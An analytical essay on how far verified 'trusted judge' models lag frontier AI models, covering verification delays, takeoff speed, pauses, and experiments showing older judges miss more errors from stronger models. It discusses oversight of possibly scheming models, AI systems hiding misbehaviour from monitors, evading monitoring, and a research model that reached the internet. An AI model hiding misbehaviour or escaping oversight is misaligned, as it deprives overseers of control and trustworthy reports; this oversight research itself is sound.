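Once new models are above the trust ceiling, the gap grows at the full rate g, or 14 points a year. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) compares rules for AI research and distinguishes a lag, which allows models once they reach a certain age, from a freeze, which bars models above a chosen capability level. The allowed level keeps rising under a lag but stays fixed under a freeze. A trust ceiling has the same effect as a freeze, although nobody chose it.

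The effect on the gap is delayed. Suppose the model released in month 12 is the first one above the ceiling. Earlier models are still being verified, and they keep passing until month 18. The gap stays at 10.5 points until month 21, when the month-12 model should become a trusted judge but doesn't. So for nine months, the developer's figures look normal even though it can't verify any of its newest models.

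### Telling the cases apart

If the gap is widening because of a queue, adding staff or skipping part of the queue would fix it, but neither would help if the cause is a ceiling.

You can't tell from release and acceptance dates alone why the lag is growing. In the queue example, each model waits longer than the one before, so the time from release to acceptance grows from 9 months to 15 to 21. The dates would be the same if verification itself took two years longer for each year later a model was released. To distinguish the two cases, the developer also has to record when verification of each model started.

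| Case | Growth of gap, points a year | Time between new trusted judges | What the records contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models in parallel | 0 | 3 months | Work starts at once and takes 9 months |
| One team, skipping | 0 on average | 9 months | Work never starts on most models |
| One team, every model | 9.3 | 9 months | Models wait longer and longer for work to start |
| Longer verification (v = 0.5) | 4.7 | 4.5 months | Work starts at once but takes longer each time |
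| Trust ceiling | 14 | No new judges | Work starts at once and never reaches a verdict |

A ceiling is the hardest of these to confirm, because a verification that will never finish looks just like one that hasn't finished yet. The developer can first put a small, weak new model through the same process. If it passes on schedule, the team and its methods are working, and the trouble lies in the capability of the larger models. If extra months of work on a large model then reduce the doubt about it, verification is slow but has not hit a ceiling.

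Medical research offers a real case of a growing lag, but the pattern is misleading. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) measured how old the newest model named in each study was when the study was published. The average age rose from about four months in early 2023 to eighteen in mid-2026, or roughly a third of a year per year. That is almost exactly what v = 0.5 would produce. Randomised trials seemed to confirm that slow work was the cause, since the median trial tested a model that was 21 months old at publication, compared with 3 months for the median preprint.

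But among studies of model families still under development, trials were no further behind than other studies. The main difference was that 62% of trials tested a discontinued family, compared with 16% of preprints. Only 22 trials used a current family, so slow research could still have some effect. Bin Tareaf and colleagues conclude that the choice of model explains the pattern better than the length of the research. Verifying a judge differs from running a medical trial, but a verification team that starts with an old model would have the same problem, because the model's age at the start adds directly to the lag.

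Nobody outside the companies can currently run these checks. Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics for tracking automated AI research and its oversight, but none records when a model became trusted. The closest metric is a list of actions AI systems may take with different levels of human approval. If companies added dates and model names to such lists, outsiders could work out most of the table above.

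### What the arithmetic leaves out

The formulas assume that every model below the ceiling passes. If only a share p of them do, and failures are independent, the newest trusted judge in the parallel case is on average (1 − p)/p generations older. If half of all models pass, the judge is one generation older and the gap is 14 points. If a quarter pass, it is three generations older and the gap is 21 points, twice what it would be if every model passed. Independence is doubtful, though, because successive models from one developer share much of their training and would probably fail for the same reasons, and a long run of failures would look like a ceiling.

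A developer may also trust a model for some tasks sooner than for others. For example, the developer might accept a model as a judge of computer code after three months and as a judge of research proposals after nine. Its judges would then be 3.5 points behind on code and 10.5 points behind on research, so no single figure would describe both gaps.

Evidence from one model may carry over to the next, which would shorten V. One option annawang lists is to start the waiting period with an earlier saved version of a model, if it is similar enough to the final one. If six of the nine months of evidence carried over, the gap would fall to 3.5 points. However, a flaw the testers missed in the earlier version could carry over too.

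Finally, trusted models may not stay trusted. EleutherAI predicted that newer tests would find more misbehaviour in the same models, and found support for this in Anthropic's published model documents. If a judge lost its trusted status for this reason, a developer that verifies in parallel would fall back on the previous judge, which is 3.5 points weaker, for three months at most.

Some approvals may need regular renewal even if nobody finds a fault. *The Verification Tax* (2026) estimates how long a check of a model's calibration (how well its stated confidence matches its accuracy) stays valid, by dividing the error that users can tolerate by the rate at which the error drifts. The estimates range from months in medicine to hours in financial trading. No one has a comparable figure for honesty. If approvals did expire, verification teams would have to split their time between renewals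 and new models. Under a ceiling, the developer would have to keep running and renewing the same old judge long after its customers had switched to newer models.

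## Frontier growth rates and takeoff speed

The running example's rate of 14 points a year is the slope of a straight line that Epoch AI fitted to the 13 models that set a record on its Capabilities Index between September 2024 and June 2026. The line starts with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The line for earlier models rises by only 6 points a year. At that rate, a nine-month verification would leave a judge 4.5 points behind the frontier instead of 10.5.

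The newest models score above the trend line, which reaches about 168 when extended to mid-November 2026, with a 90% prediction interval of 164 to 174. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174, and Epoch reported a week later that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. The six-point gap equals about five months of progress at the old rate. This could be the start of a faster trend, but two models are too few to tell.

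The line also follows the best public model from any company, and the lead changes often. Globaia, a dashboard built on Epoch's data, counts 12 changes since GPT-4. A developer's judge has to keep up with that developer's own models, which improve less smoothly. Suppose Anthropic needed nine months from public release to trust a judge. On the day Fable 5.2 came out, Anthropic's newest trusted judge would have been Claude Opus 4.6, released in February with a score of 155, leaving a gap of 19 points. The same calculation for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April, gives 14 points. Both figures overstate the usual gap a little, because a gap is widest on the day of a release, and they may change as Epoch recalculates its scores with new results. Still, the formula's 10.5 points looks like a low estimate for either company.

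Public scores also exclude unreleased models. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), charts that Anthropic published in December include three internal models, from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2. If Anthropic wants a trusted judge for that model, the relevant gap is wider than public scores can show.

### Anthropic's faster pace

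The best evidence that progress has sped up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

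Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, the main measurement, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give values from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that this difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

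Readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Some accounts also overstate the finding. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but didn't mention that the finding covers only well-specified tasks. A judge of research proposals mostly faces tasks that are not well specified.

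METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year. But AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

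Anthropic's public estimate was slightly lower. In August it said AI had sped up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the document's indicators.

This figure is different from how much faster individual researchers work. In a July note, METR (2026) used code output to estimate how much AI helps Anthropic's researchers, and one version of the calculation gave 2.3 to 2.7 times. The note also listed reasons the extra code might be worth less than the old code, such as AI writing at greater length or people producing low-value code because it now takes so little effort. Even if 2.5 were the correct figure for coding, the frontier would not move 2.5 times as fast, since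 research also involves choosing experiments and waiting for them to run.

### Longer tasks and shorter release intervals

The other common measure of progress is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. The tasks are mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them.

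Time horizons on METR's original plot doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The index's growth of 14 points a year implies a similar doubling time of 4.3 months, if 5 points correspond to one doubling, as they did when the index launched. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated a slower rate for cybersecurity tasks, with a doubling time of at most eight months, but its data stop at October 2025.

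Long time horizons are harder to measure. METR warned in May 2026 that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, and the November update by Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks. The same proportional increase in time horizon may also represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

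Ramez Naam's more basic objection is that real research looks nothing like these tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated horizons with OpenAI's and Google's figures on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. If he is right, 14 points a year overstates how fast the policy is improving at research. It would also overstate the judge's past improvement, so the gap on research could be smaller than the index suggests.

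Release intervals are easier to establish. The table uses the models that Epoch AI had scored by 13 August 2026, but excludes a company's smaller and cheaper models if it also had a larger line.

| Developer | Releases counted in 2026 | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Fable 5, Opus 5 | 42 days |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol | 51 days |
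| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3.5 Flash, 3.6 Flash, 3.7 Flash | 58 days |
| xAI | Grok 4.20, 4.3 Beta, 4.5, 4.6 | 59 days |

Google's average depends on its smaller Flash models, and only the last of the three beat Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic and OpenAI put out a new model about every month and a half, which is half the interval the running example assumes. If verification takes nine months, their judges would be six generations old and six verifications would be under way at any time, but the gap in points would be the same. Some of those verifications would also be a poor use of staff, since a new release isn't always an improvement. Opus 5, for example, scored about a point below Fable 5, which came out six weeks earlier.

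### Slow, fast and discontinuous takeoff

All these rates describe past growth, while takeoff speed is how quickly capability grows once AI does much of the research that improves AI. Under a well-known test that Paul Christiano proposed in 2018, takeoff is slow if the world economy completes a doubling over four years before it first completes one in a single year. Even a slow takeoff would be faster than any growth in economic history.

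For trusted judges, it is more useful to measure takeoff speed against the time a developer needs to verify one model. In a slow takeoff, the growth rate changes little during that time; in a fast takeoff, it multiplies. In a discontinuous takeoff, a single new model brings a gain that would have taken years on the previous trend.

Forecasts differ mainly in what they assume about the feedback from better AI to faster research. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider a world where AI does all the research and the stock of hardware is fixed. Everything then depends on a number r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles. Better software means more AI research effort, but each further improvement is harder to find. The two effects combine into a simple rule:

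time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

Progress accelerates if r is above 1. When r is 2, for example, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before. The acceleration dies out if r is below 1, and at 0.7 each doubling takes about 35% longer than the last.

The usual objection to a fast takeoff is that AI research needs computing power to run experiments, not just ideas. If experiments take up half of the research time and AI can't shorten them, then even infinitely fast thinking would only double the speed of research. Whitfill and Wu (2025) looked for this bottleneck in data from leading AI companies. In one version of their analysis, compute and research labour could replace each other, and in another they could not, so the question is still open.

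*AI 2027* falls between these positions. Its fictional company has a huge workforce of superhuman AI coders in March 2027, but algorithmic progress is only four times as fast as without AI, because of bottlenecks and diminishing returns to extra coding labour. In a later model by the same forecasters, AI automates coding first and then research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments. How quickly taste improves in that model largely determines whether progress keeps accelerating.

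Comparing these forecasts requires a common unit of progress. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) uses effective compute, which is how many times more computing power an older model's developers would have needed to match a newer model with the algorithms they had at the time. In some economic models, effective compute grows as much in months as it would in many years at the current pace. Chan and colleagues say the empirical evidence for such scenarios is limited, but they think at least some speed-up is plausible.

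In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) agree that capabilities will keep improving quickly and that AI will transform society. But they argue that people and organisations must change how they work before AI has its effects, and that this takes much longer than building a better model. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it ends in superintelligence. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

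METR's November results fit that last point. In one test, models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A trusted judge and its verifiers would have to do similar tasks.

Slow adoption in the wider economy would give society time to respond, which is why Kapoor and his co-authors strongly emphasise reforming institutions and making society resilient. It offers less protection inside an AI company, which can use a new model for research long before its customers have adjusted to the last one. Verification, however, is the kind of organisational work that Kapoor and his co-authors expect to change slowly. If they are right about organisations and the frontier still speeds up, trusted judges will fall further behind frontier models.

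### When AI speeds up verification too

AI that speeds up research should also speed up some of the work of verifying models. To see how the two effects combine, let s be the factor by which AI speeds up frontier progress, so that the frontier gains s × g points a year. Divide verification into a part H that AI can't speed up and a part A that it speeds up by the same factor. Verification then takes H + A/s, and the gap is:

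gap = s × g × (H + A/s) = g(sH + A)

The accelerated part of verification contributes gA points to the gap whatever the value of s, because its duration shrinks by the same factor that frontier growth speeds up. H's contribution grows in proportion to s. With H at 3 months, A at 6 months and g at 14 points a year, the gap quadruples as s goes from 1 to 10, even though verification takes less than half as long.

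| Speed-up s | Frontier growth, points a year | Verification time, months | Gap | Gap if verification gets no faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 9 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 28 | 6 | 14 | 21 |
| 5 | 70 | 4.2 | 24.5 | 52.5 |
| 10 | 140 | 3.6 | 42 | 105 |

A developer that tracked only its judge's age would think things were improving. The gap also reaches these long-run values only after the frontier has grown at the new rate for as long as a full verification takes.

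METR's estimate of 1.9 for Anthropic corresponds to a gap of about 13.7 points, and its confidence interval corresponds to a range of 12.3 to 16.8. If verification hasn't become faster, the same estimate gives a gap of 20 points, close to the 19-point gap between Opus 4.6 and Fable 5.2. One pair of models doesn't prove much, but nobody has published evidence that verification has kept pace.

The split between H and A matters more than their total. If AI couldn't speed up six, rather than three, of the nine months, the gap at s = 5 would be 38.5 points. METR's testing shows how hard it is to move work out of H. The roughly 1,000 runs in a time-horizon evaluation should take about a day, but the whole process takes at least one to two weeks because staff have to get access to the model, repair broken tasks and infrastructure, and review runs that look like cheating. H also includes waiting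 for a judge to build up a clean record. Designing new tests belongs there too for now, if AI-designed evaluations are as poor as METR's staff found them.

The formula optimistically gives verification the same speed-up as research. Chan and colleagues note that safety may be harder to accelerate because it is harder to measure, especially if AI systems hide misbehaviour. If a research agent proposes a better training method, people can test the method on a benchmark without trusting the agent. But if an untrusted agent reports finding no signs of deception in a new model, the report on its own doesn't show that the model is safe. The AI that speeds up verification must therefore be trusted itself, or people must check its work.

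Both solutions take time. If only trusted models may help, verification gets its speed-up from an older generation. If the newest models speed up research fivefold but the trusted ones speed up verification only twofold, the gap is 70 × (3 + 6/2)/12 = 35 points, not 24.5. If the developer uses the newest models and has people redo a fifth of the models' work as a check, 1.2 months move from A to H. The gap is then about 30 points at s = 5 and about 55 at s = 10. People might check some work much faster than they could do it, such as confirming that a transcript an AI flagged is bad, but confirming that the AI missed nothing takes far longer.

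### A sudden jump

A discontinuity is worse than fast growth because the developer gets the stronger policy on the first day but the stronger judge only after verifying it. Suppose one release adds 20 points on top of the usual growth. The gap jumps from 10.5 points to 30.5 and stays there for nine months, until the new model becomes a trusted judge. If the same 20 points had come gradually over two years, the frontier would have grown by 24 points a year and the gap would have reached 18.

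Every model that finishes verification during those nine months predates the jump, so verifying them sooner helps very little. The 30.5-point gap would last longer if the new model needs more testing time than its predecessors or is above the trust ceiling.

The record so far contains no jump of that size. In Epoch's reasoning-model series, the largest step from one record to the next was 6 points, between o1-mini and o1 in late 2024. Smaller jumps are hard to tell from faster growth. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) replotted METR's chart of Anthropic's models, on which the recent trend is 29 points a year. The data also fit a jump when the company introduced its larger Mythos models, combined with growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. The reanalysis is informal, and the chart omits most of the evidence. The distinction still matters, because a jump widens the gap for one verification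 period, while faster growth widens it for as long as it continues.

### Slowing the frontier

A developer can also narrow the gap by slowing down. If verification takes nine months and the developer wants its judge to be no more than 5 points behind, the frontier can grow by at most 6.7 points a year. That is slightly faster than progress before reasoning models and less than half the current rate.

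OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a version of this in November 2026. AI companies would adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and none would cross a limit until it had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. Pretraining loss measures a model's error in predicting text, before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and behave as an assistant. A limit tied to oversight suits this problem well, because slow verification would then delay frontier models instead of widening the gap between them and trusted judges.

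Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's loss curve, but argued that loss alone is a poor limit because it doesn't capture anything a model gains from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists his examples. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. A judge could therefore fall 10 points behind under a cap on loss without the policy approaching the limit.

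Companies could also change the loss figure by altering how they train or test a model, and a cap might push them towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Kaplan would combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last two are especially relevant here because evasion affects how long verification takes, and the research speedup affects how fast the frontier moves during that time.

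A cap on the computing power used in training would have a similar loophole, because better algorithms can widen the gap between trusted judges and frontier models without larger training runs. 机器之心 reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were each trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

Outsiders would need a way to check that a company was keeping to a limit. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research AI does, how well the company oversees its agents and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access to internal data. The access matters more than the published figures, given how much METR had to leave out of its assessment.

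Actual pauses have been short. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model reached the internet. At 14 points a year, an eleven-day pause gains about 0.4 points if verification continues during it. OpenAI paused evaluation too, so the benefit may have been smaller.

Even that benefit is temporary. A pause of length p reduces the gap from gV to g(V − p) only while the pause falls between the judge's release and the present. Once the judge is a model released after the pause, the gap returns to gV. With nine months of verification, an eleven-day pause therefore narrows the gap by 0.4 points for less than nine months. To close the gap completely, a developer would have to pause for the full nine months, and the gap would start to reopen with the next model.

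A lasting reduction requires a lower growth rate, and one company may be reluctant to slow down if its competitors don't. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow and would place government evaluators inside AI companies. But most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to start, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). At the current rate, the frontier would gain 21 points in that time.

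## Measured accuracy of fixed judges on stronger models

A wide capability gap is a problem for a developer only if the judge's verdicts get worse as the policy pulls ahead. A direct test is to have the same judge evaluate answers from increasingly strong models. Two experiments from 2025 did this, and the judge got worse in both. The accuracy cost measures how much of that loss a newer judge would avoid, which is harder to determine.

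### Fifteen models grading one another

Zhou and colleagues used fifteen models, each both to attempt problems and to judge attempts. Fourteen were open models with between 2 and 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network, a rough measure of its size), and the other was OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers drew 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 knowledge problems and 901 problems in reasoning about short texts from 12 benchmarks. Every model attempted every problem 64 times. A judge then read a problem and one attempt at it, without seeing the right answer, and wrote out its reasoning before marking the attempt correct or incorrect.

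The difficulty of a problem was measured by the average success rate of all fifteen models on it. A strong model mostly fails on hard problems, so its errors might be hard to spot only because the problems are hard. To control for this, the comparison of error detection used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once, with one wrong answer from each model per problem.

Even so, the judges missed far more of the stronger models' errors. On mathematics, the judge Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. (The last number in each name is the size in billions of parameters.) Even if it accepted every correct answer from Qwen3-32B, its balanced accuracy would be only 58.5%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Acceptance rates were mostly above 70% and rose towards 100% as the models being judged improved. Nearly every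 judge showed the same pattern in all three subjects.

The pattern also appeared with a much larger judge, Qwen3-235B, and with two other sets of instructions, one of which told the judge to solve the problem itself first. Two reasoning models also caught fewer errors as the policies improved, though their decline looks milder.

Harder problems instead lowered the acceptance rate. Judges often work out their own answer and reject anything that doesn't match it, so a judge that can't solve the problem will reject correct work. In 39.1% of GPT-4o's wrongful rejections on the hard problems, the judge's own solution contained a mistake. A frontier policy is stronger than its predecessors and also gets harder work, so an old judge could both miss more of its errors and reject more of its good answers.

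### Why stronger models' errors are harder to catch

Zhou's group thinks weak models make errors that are easy to see, while strong models tend to make one early mistake and then reason coherently from it. In one of their examples, Llama-3.1-8B was asked for the probability that two numbers, each picked at random from the first six primes, have an even sum. It correctly worked out which combinations give an even sum, but then included the other combinations too and concluded that the probability was 1. Qwen2.5-72B caught the contradiction and found the right answer, 13/18.

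GPT-4o left out the case where both numbers are 2. Its later steps were all sound, and its answer was 25/36. Qwen2.5-72B accepted this answer, although it had solved the same problem correctly when it graded the weaker model.

So a judge can miss an error on a problem it can solve, and this seems to be common. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* found that models are often less accurate at checking answers than at solving the same tasks, in multiple-choice questions, programming and multi-step problems. This is a problem for recursive reward modelling and similar schemes, which assume that checking is easier than solving.

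To test the explanation on more than a few examples, Zhou and colleagues had another model, GPT-4.1-mini, check 98,782 wrong answers for self-contradictions, basic arithmetic or factual errors, and missing final answers. The stronger the policy, the fewer of its wrong answers had any of these faults.

That is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it, because stronger models differ from weaker ones in many ways. A better test would take wrong answers from a single policy and check whether the judge is more likely to miss those without surface faults. GPT-4.1-mini is also a judge, and it too may overlook contradictions in well-written work.

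Faulty answer keys could also account for part of the decline. If the key to a problem is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly gets marked as wrong, and a judge that accepts its answer appears to have missed an error. This would happen more often with strong models than with weak ones. Restricting the comparison to problems that every model got "wrong" at least once also makes faulty keys more common in the sample. The experimenters checked for correct answers in an unusual format, but that doesn't catch faulty keys. I doubt faulty keys could explain the whole drop in detection from 68% to 17%, but the true figure for Qwen3-32B may be somewhat higher than 17%.

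### How much a better judge adds

The accuracy a developer loses by using an old judge instead of a newer one can shrink even as both judges catch a smaller share of errors. In an invented example, the old judge catches 60% of a policy's errors and the newer judge catches 80%. On a much stronger policy, they catch 15% and 25%. The loss falls from 20 percentage points to 10, but the old judge now misses 85% of the errors.

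Zhou and colleagues found that as policies got stronger, two judges, GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, both caught fewer errors and their detection rates moved closer together. On text reasoning with the strongest policy, both caught fewer than half of the errors, and Qwen2.5-7B caught more than GPT-4o.

They also measured how useful each judge was as a filter, by comparing the share of correct answers before and after discarding everything the judge rejected. The gap between the two judges narrowed on this measure too, partly because stronger policies make fewer errors for a judge to remove. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of a weak policy's correct answers and rejects 68% of its wrong ones. If half of the policy's answers are correct, filtering raises the share to about 74%, a gain of 24 points. If a stronger policy is right 80% of the time and the judge accepts 95% of its correct answers,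 rejecting 68% of the wrong ones gives a gain of only 12 points. Rejecting 17% of them gives a gain of 2 points.

In the experiment, filtering answers with either judge gained the strong policies at most about 10 points, but it helped weaker policies much more. On one set of moderately easy mathematics problems, filtering both models' answers with GPT-4o reduced the gap between Gemma2-9B and the larger, better-scoring Gemma2-27B from 10.3 points to 2.5.

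GPT-4o was the strong judge in the comparison, but it was probably no better at mathematics than the best policies it graded. On one band of hard problems, the best solvers, including Qwen3-32B, succeeded about 60% of the time. The experiment therefore showed the gap narrowing between two judges that had both fallen behind. This suggests that a developer may gain little from replacing an eighteen-month-old judge with a nine-month-old one. The accuracy loss, however, compares the trusted judge with a judge of the policy's own generation, which might still be much better than either, so the experiment doesn't quite show that the loss must shrink as the frontier advances.

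Across the full set of judges, skill at solving problems seems to carry over to judging, but weakly and unevenly. This table gives approximate figures for mathematics, with each judge grading all fifteen policies.

| Average success rate on the problems | Solving rates of the two judges compared | Balanced accuracy of the two as judges |
|---|---|---|
| 20–30% | 40% and 60% | 70% and 70% |
| 40–50% | 50% and 80% | 70% and 75% |
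| 90–100% | both nearly 100% | 10 points apart |

On the hardest of these problems, better solvers were no better as judges. On the medium-difficulty problems, judges that scored 30 points higher at solving had only 5 points higher balanced accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B could both solve nearly all of the easiest problems, so something other than solving skill separated them as judges, perhaps the ability to notice subtle flaws in plausible arguments, which a general capability score would miss.

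### Frontier mathematics

Newer judges had a much larger advantage in *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which tested judges on proofs written by leading models of the time. It used 200 solutions from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 problems from ten recent mathematics competitions. Most of the problems had no short final answer to check, so mathematicians graded all 1,860 steps by hand, which took over 500 hours. A solution counted as correct only if every step was correct and properly justified. By that standard, Claude Sonnet 4 got 4 of its 72 solutions right.

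The test covered 29 judges. The table gives the balanced accuracy of seven of them, for whole solutions, for individual steps and for naming the first wrong step. (A coin toss would get 50% in the first two columns and much less in the third.)

| Judge | Whole solutions | Individual steps | First wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.7% | 86.5% | 70.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.7% | 83.4% | 52.5% |
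| gpt-oss-20B | 83.9% | 75.2% | 46.1% |
| o3 | 83.2% | 78.7% | 60.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 78.2% | 70.6% | 53.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61.1% | 56.0% | 26.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.9% | 56.2% | 52.4% |

If we take GPT-5 as the frontier-generation judge, using o3 instead lowers accuracy by 6.5 percentage points, and using GPT-4.1 lowers it by almost 31. The loss with GPT-4.1 is nearly five times as large, even though OpenAI released both models in the same week of April 2025, about four months before GPT-5.

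The obvious difference between o3 and GPT-4.1 is that only o3 is a reasoning model. If a developer trusted only models from before such a change in training, its judge would be far worse than the judge's age suggests. GPT-4.1 also failed in the same way as the judges in Zhou's experiment. The benchmark's two summary scores imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct solutions and rejected only about 20% of the flawed ones.

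The test had only 200 solutions, so the 6.5-point difference might be due to chance, but the 31-point difference is too large for that. GPT-5 graded its own solutions as well as the others, which could have raised or lowered its score. As of late 2026, all of these models are well behind the frontier, so the figures are better evidence of which kinds of judge fail than of how much accuracy a current judge would lose.

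OpenAI's small open reasoning model, gpt-oss-20B, judged whole solutions about as well as o3 did. This is encouraging because a small model is more likely to pass a test for being too weak to scheme, so a developer who uses a trusted judge may lose less accuracy than the capability gap implies. But gpt-oss-20B was much worse than GPT-5 at finding the first wrong step, and a judge that can't locate an error is less useful to the people who have to fix it.

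Pandit and colleagues also compared scores with an older benchmark, ProcessBench, which uses easier problems and weaker policies. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a reward model that scores a solution step by step, got 78.3 out of 100 for finding the first error on ProcessBench and 37.3 on the new benchmark. Because the new benchmark has both harder problems and stronger policies, these two scores don't show how much each contributed to the drop.

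### Retraining an old judge on new answers

If a judge gets worse because it has never seen answers like the newest policy's, training it on some of them should help. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, tested this with three judges built on small open models. They sorted nine open models into a weak group, which solved 17% to 26% of a set of competition mathematics problems on a single attempt, and a strong group, which solved 42% to 50%. The strong models were mostly newer. The nine included the judges' three base models, but no judge trained on answers from its own base model. Each judge saw one correct and one incorrect answer from the same model and had to pick the correct one. It got credit only if it picked the correct answer in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

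The experimenters trained each judge in three ways: to imitate good verdicts, to prefer good verdicts to bad ones, and with a mixture of the two. They used two measures. *Future-proofing* is the change in accuracy when a judge trained on the weak group's answers grades the strong group's. The *refresh advantage* is how much more accurate a judge is on the strong group's answers if it trained on that group's answers instead of the weak group's.

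All nine combinations of judge and training method lost accuracy on the strong group, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Retraining from scratch raised accuracy by 0.3 to 7.6 points. (In the paper's text, the largest gain is for the biggest judge, Mistral-24B, but in the table of raw scores it is for Ministral-8B.) In six of the nine cases, the retrained judge was at least as accurate on the strong group's answers as the old judge had been on the weak group's.

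An option that takes fewer resources is to train the old judge further on the newer answers. The experimenters tried this only with the second training method, which is based on preferring good verdicts.

| Judge | Old judge, weak group | Old judge, strong group | Further training, strong group | Full retraining, strong group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.4% | 33.9% | 37.2% | 40.9% |
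| Ministral-8B | 56.4% | 54.9% | 54.8% | 59.2% |
| Mistral-24B | 68.6% | 65.4% | 66.1% | 69.7% |

Full retraining left all three of Singh and colleagues' judges about 4 points more accurate than further training did. Further training did almost nothing for two of them, so the scores don't support the paper's claim that further training largely removes the benefit of full retraining for those two. With a different setting for how far the judge could move from its starting point, further training lowered the accuracy of the two Mistral judges.

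Most of the decline probably comes from the strong group's answers being harder to judge, rather than from stale training. The same three models, without any judge training, also lost 2.7 to 4.7 points when they moved from the weak group's answers to the strong group's. Retraining still helps because it makes the judge better at judging the harder answers, whatever makes them hard.

The losses are small compared with the collapse in Zhou's experiment, even though the strong group solved about twice as many problems as the weak one. One likely reason is that the judge had to choose between two answers, one of which was wrong, so it couldn't just accept everything that looked sound. A developer could use this by having the judge compare several answers from the policy, but in real work all of them may be wrong.

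The subject mattered too. On questions that test knowledge more than reasoning, trained judges lost at most 1.8 points on the strong group's answers, and retraining gained 1.3 to 4.4 points. Unfamiliar questions were a bigger problem than unfamiliar models. The most accurate judge in the experiment scored 81.3% on new answers to mathematics questions from its training and 71.1% on answers to questions outside that training. People will use a frontier policy for work that earlier models couldn't do, so its judge will face new questions as well as new answers.

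Retraining a trusted judge has two drawbacks that the experiment didn't face. It requires ground-truth labels for the newest policy's answers, which are scarce in the areas where the developer most needs a judge. Also, the retrained judge is no longer the model that the developer verified. Some of the evidence of its honesty may carry over, but the developer has trained it on material from an untrusted model, so at least some of the tests would need repeating. If those tests took three months and the frontier gained 14 points a year, the frontier would have moved 3.5 points beyond the judge's training by the time the judge returned to service.

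### Errors that judge and policy share

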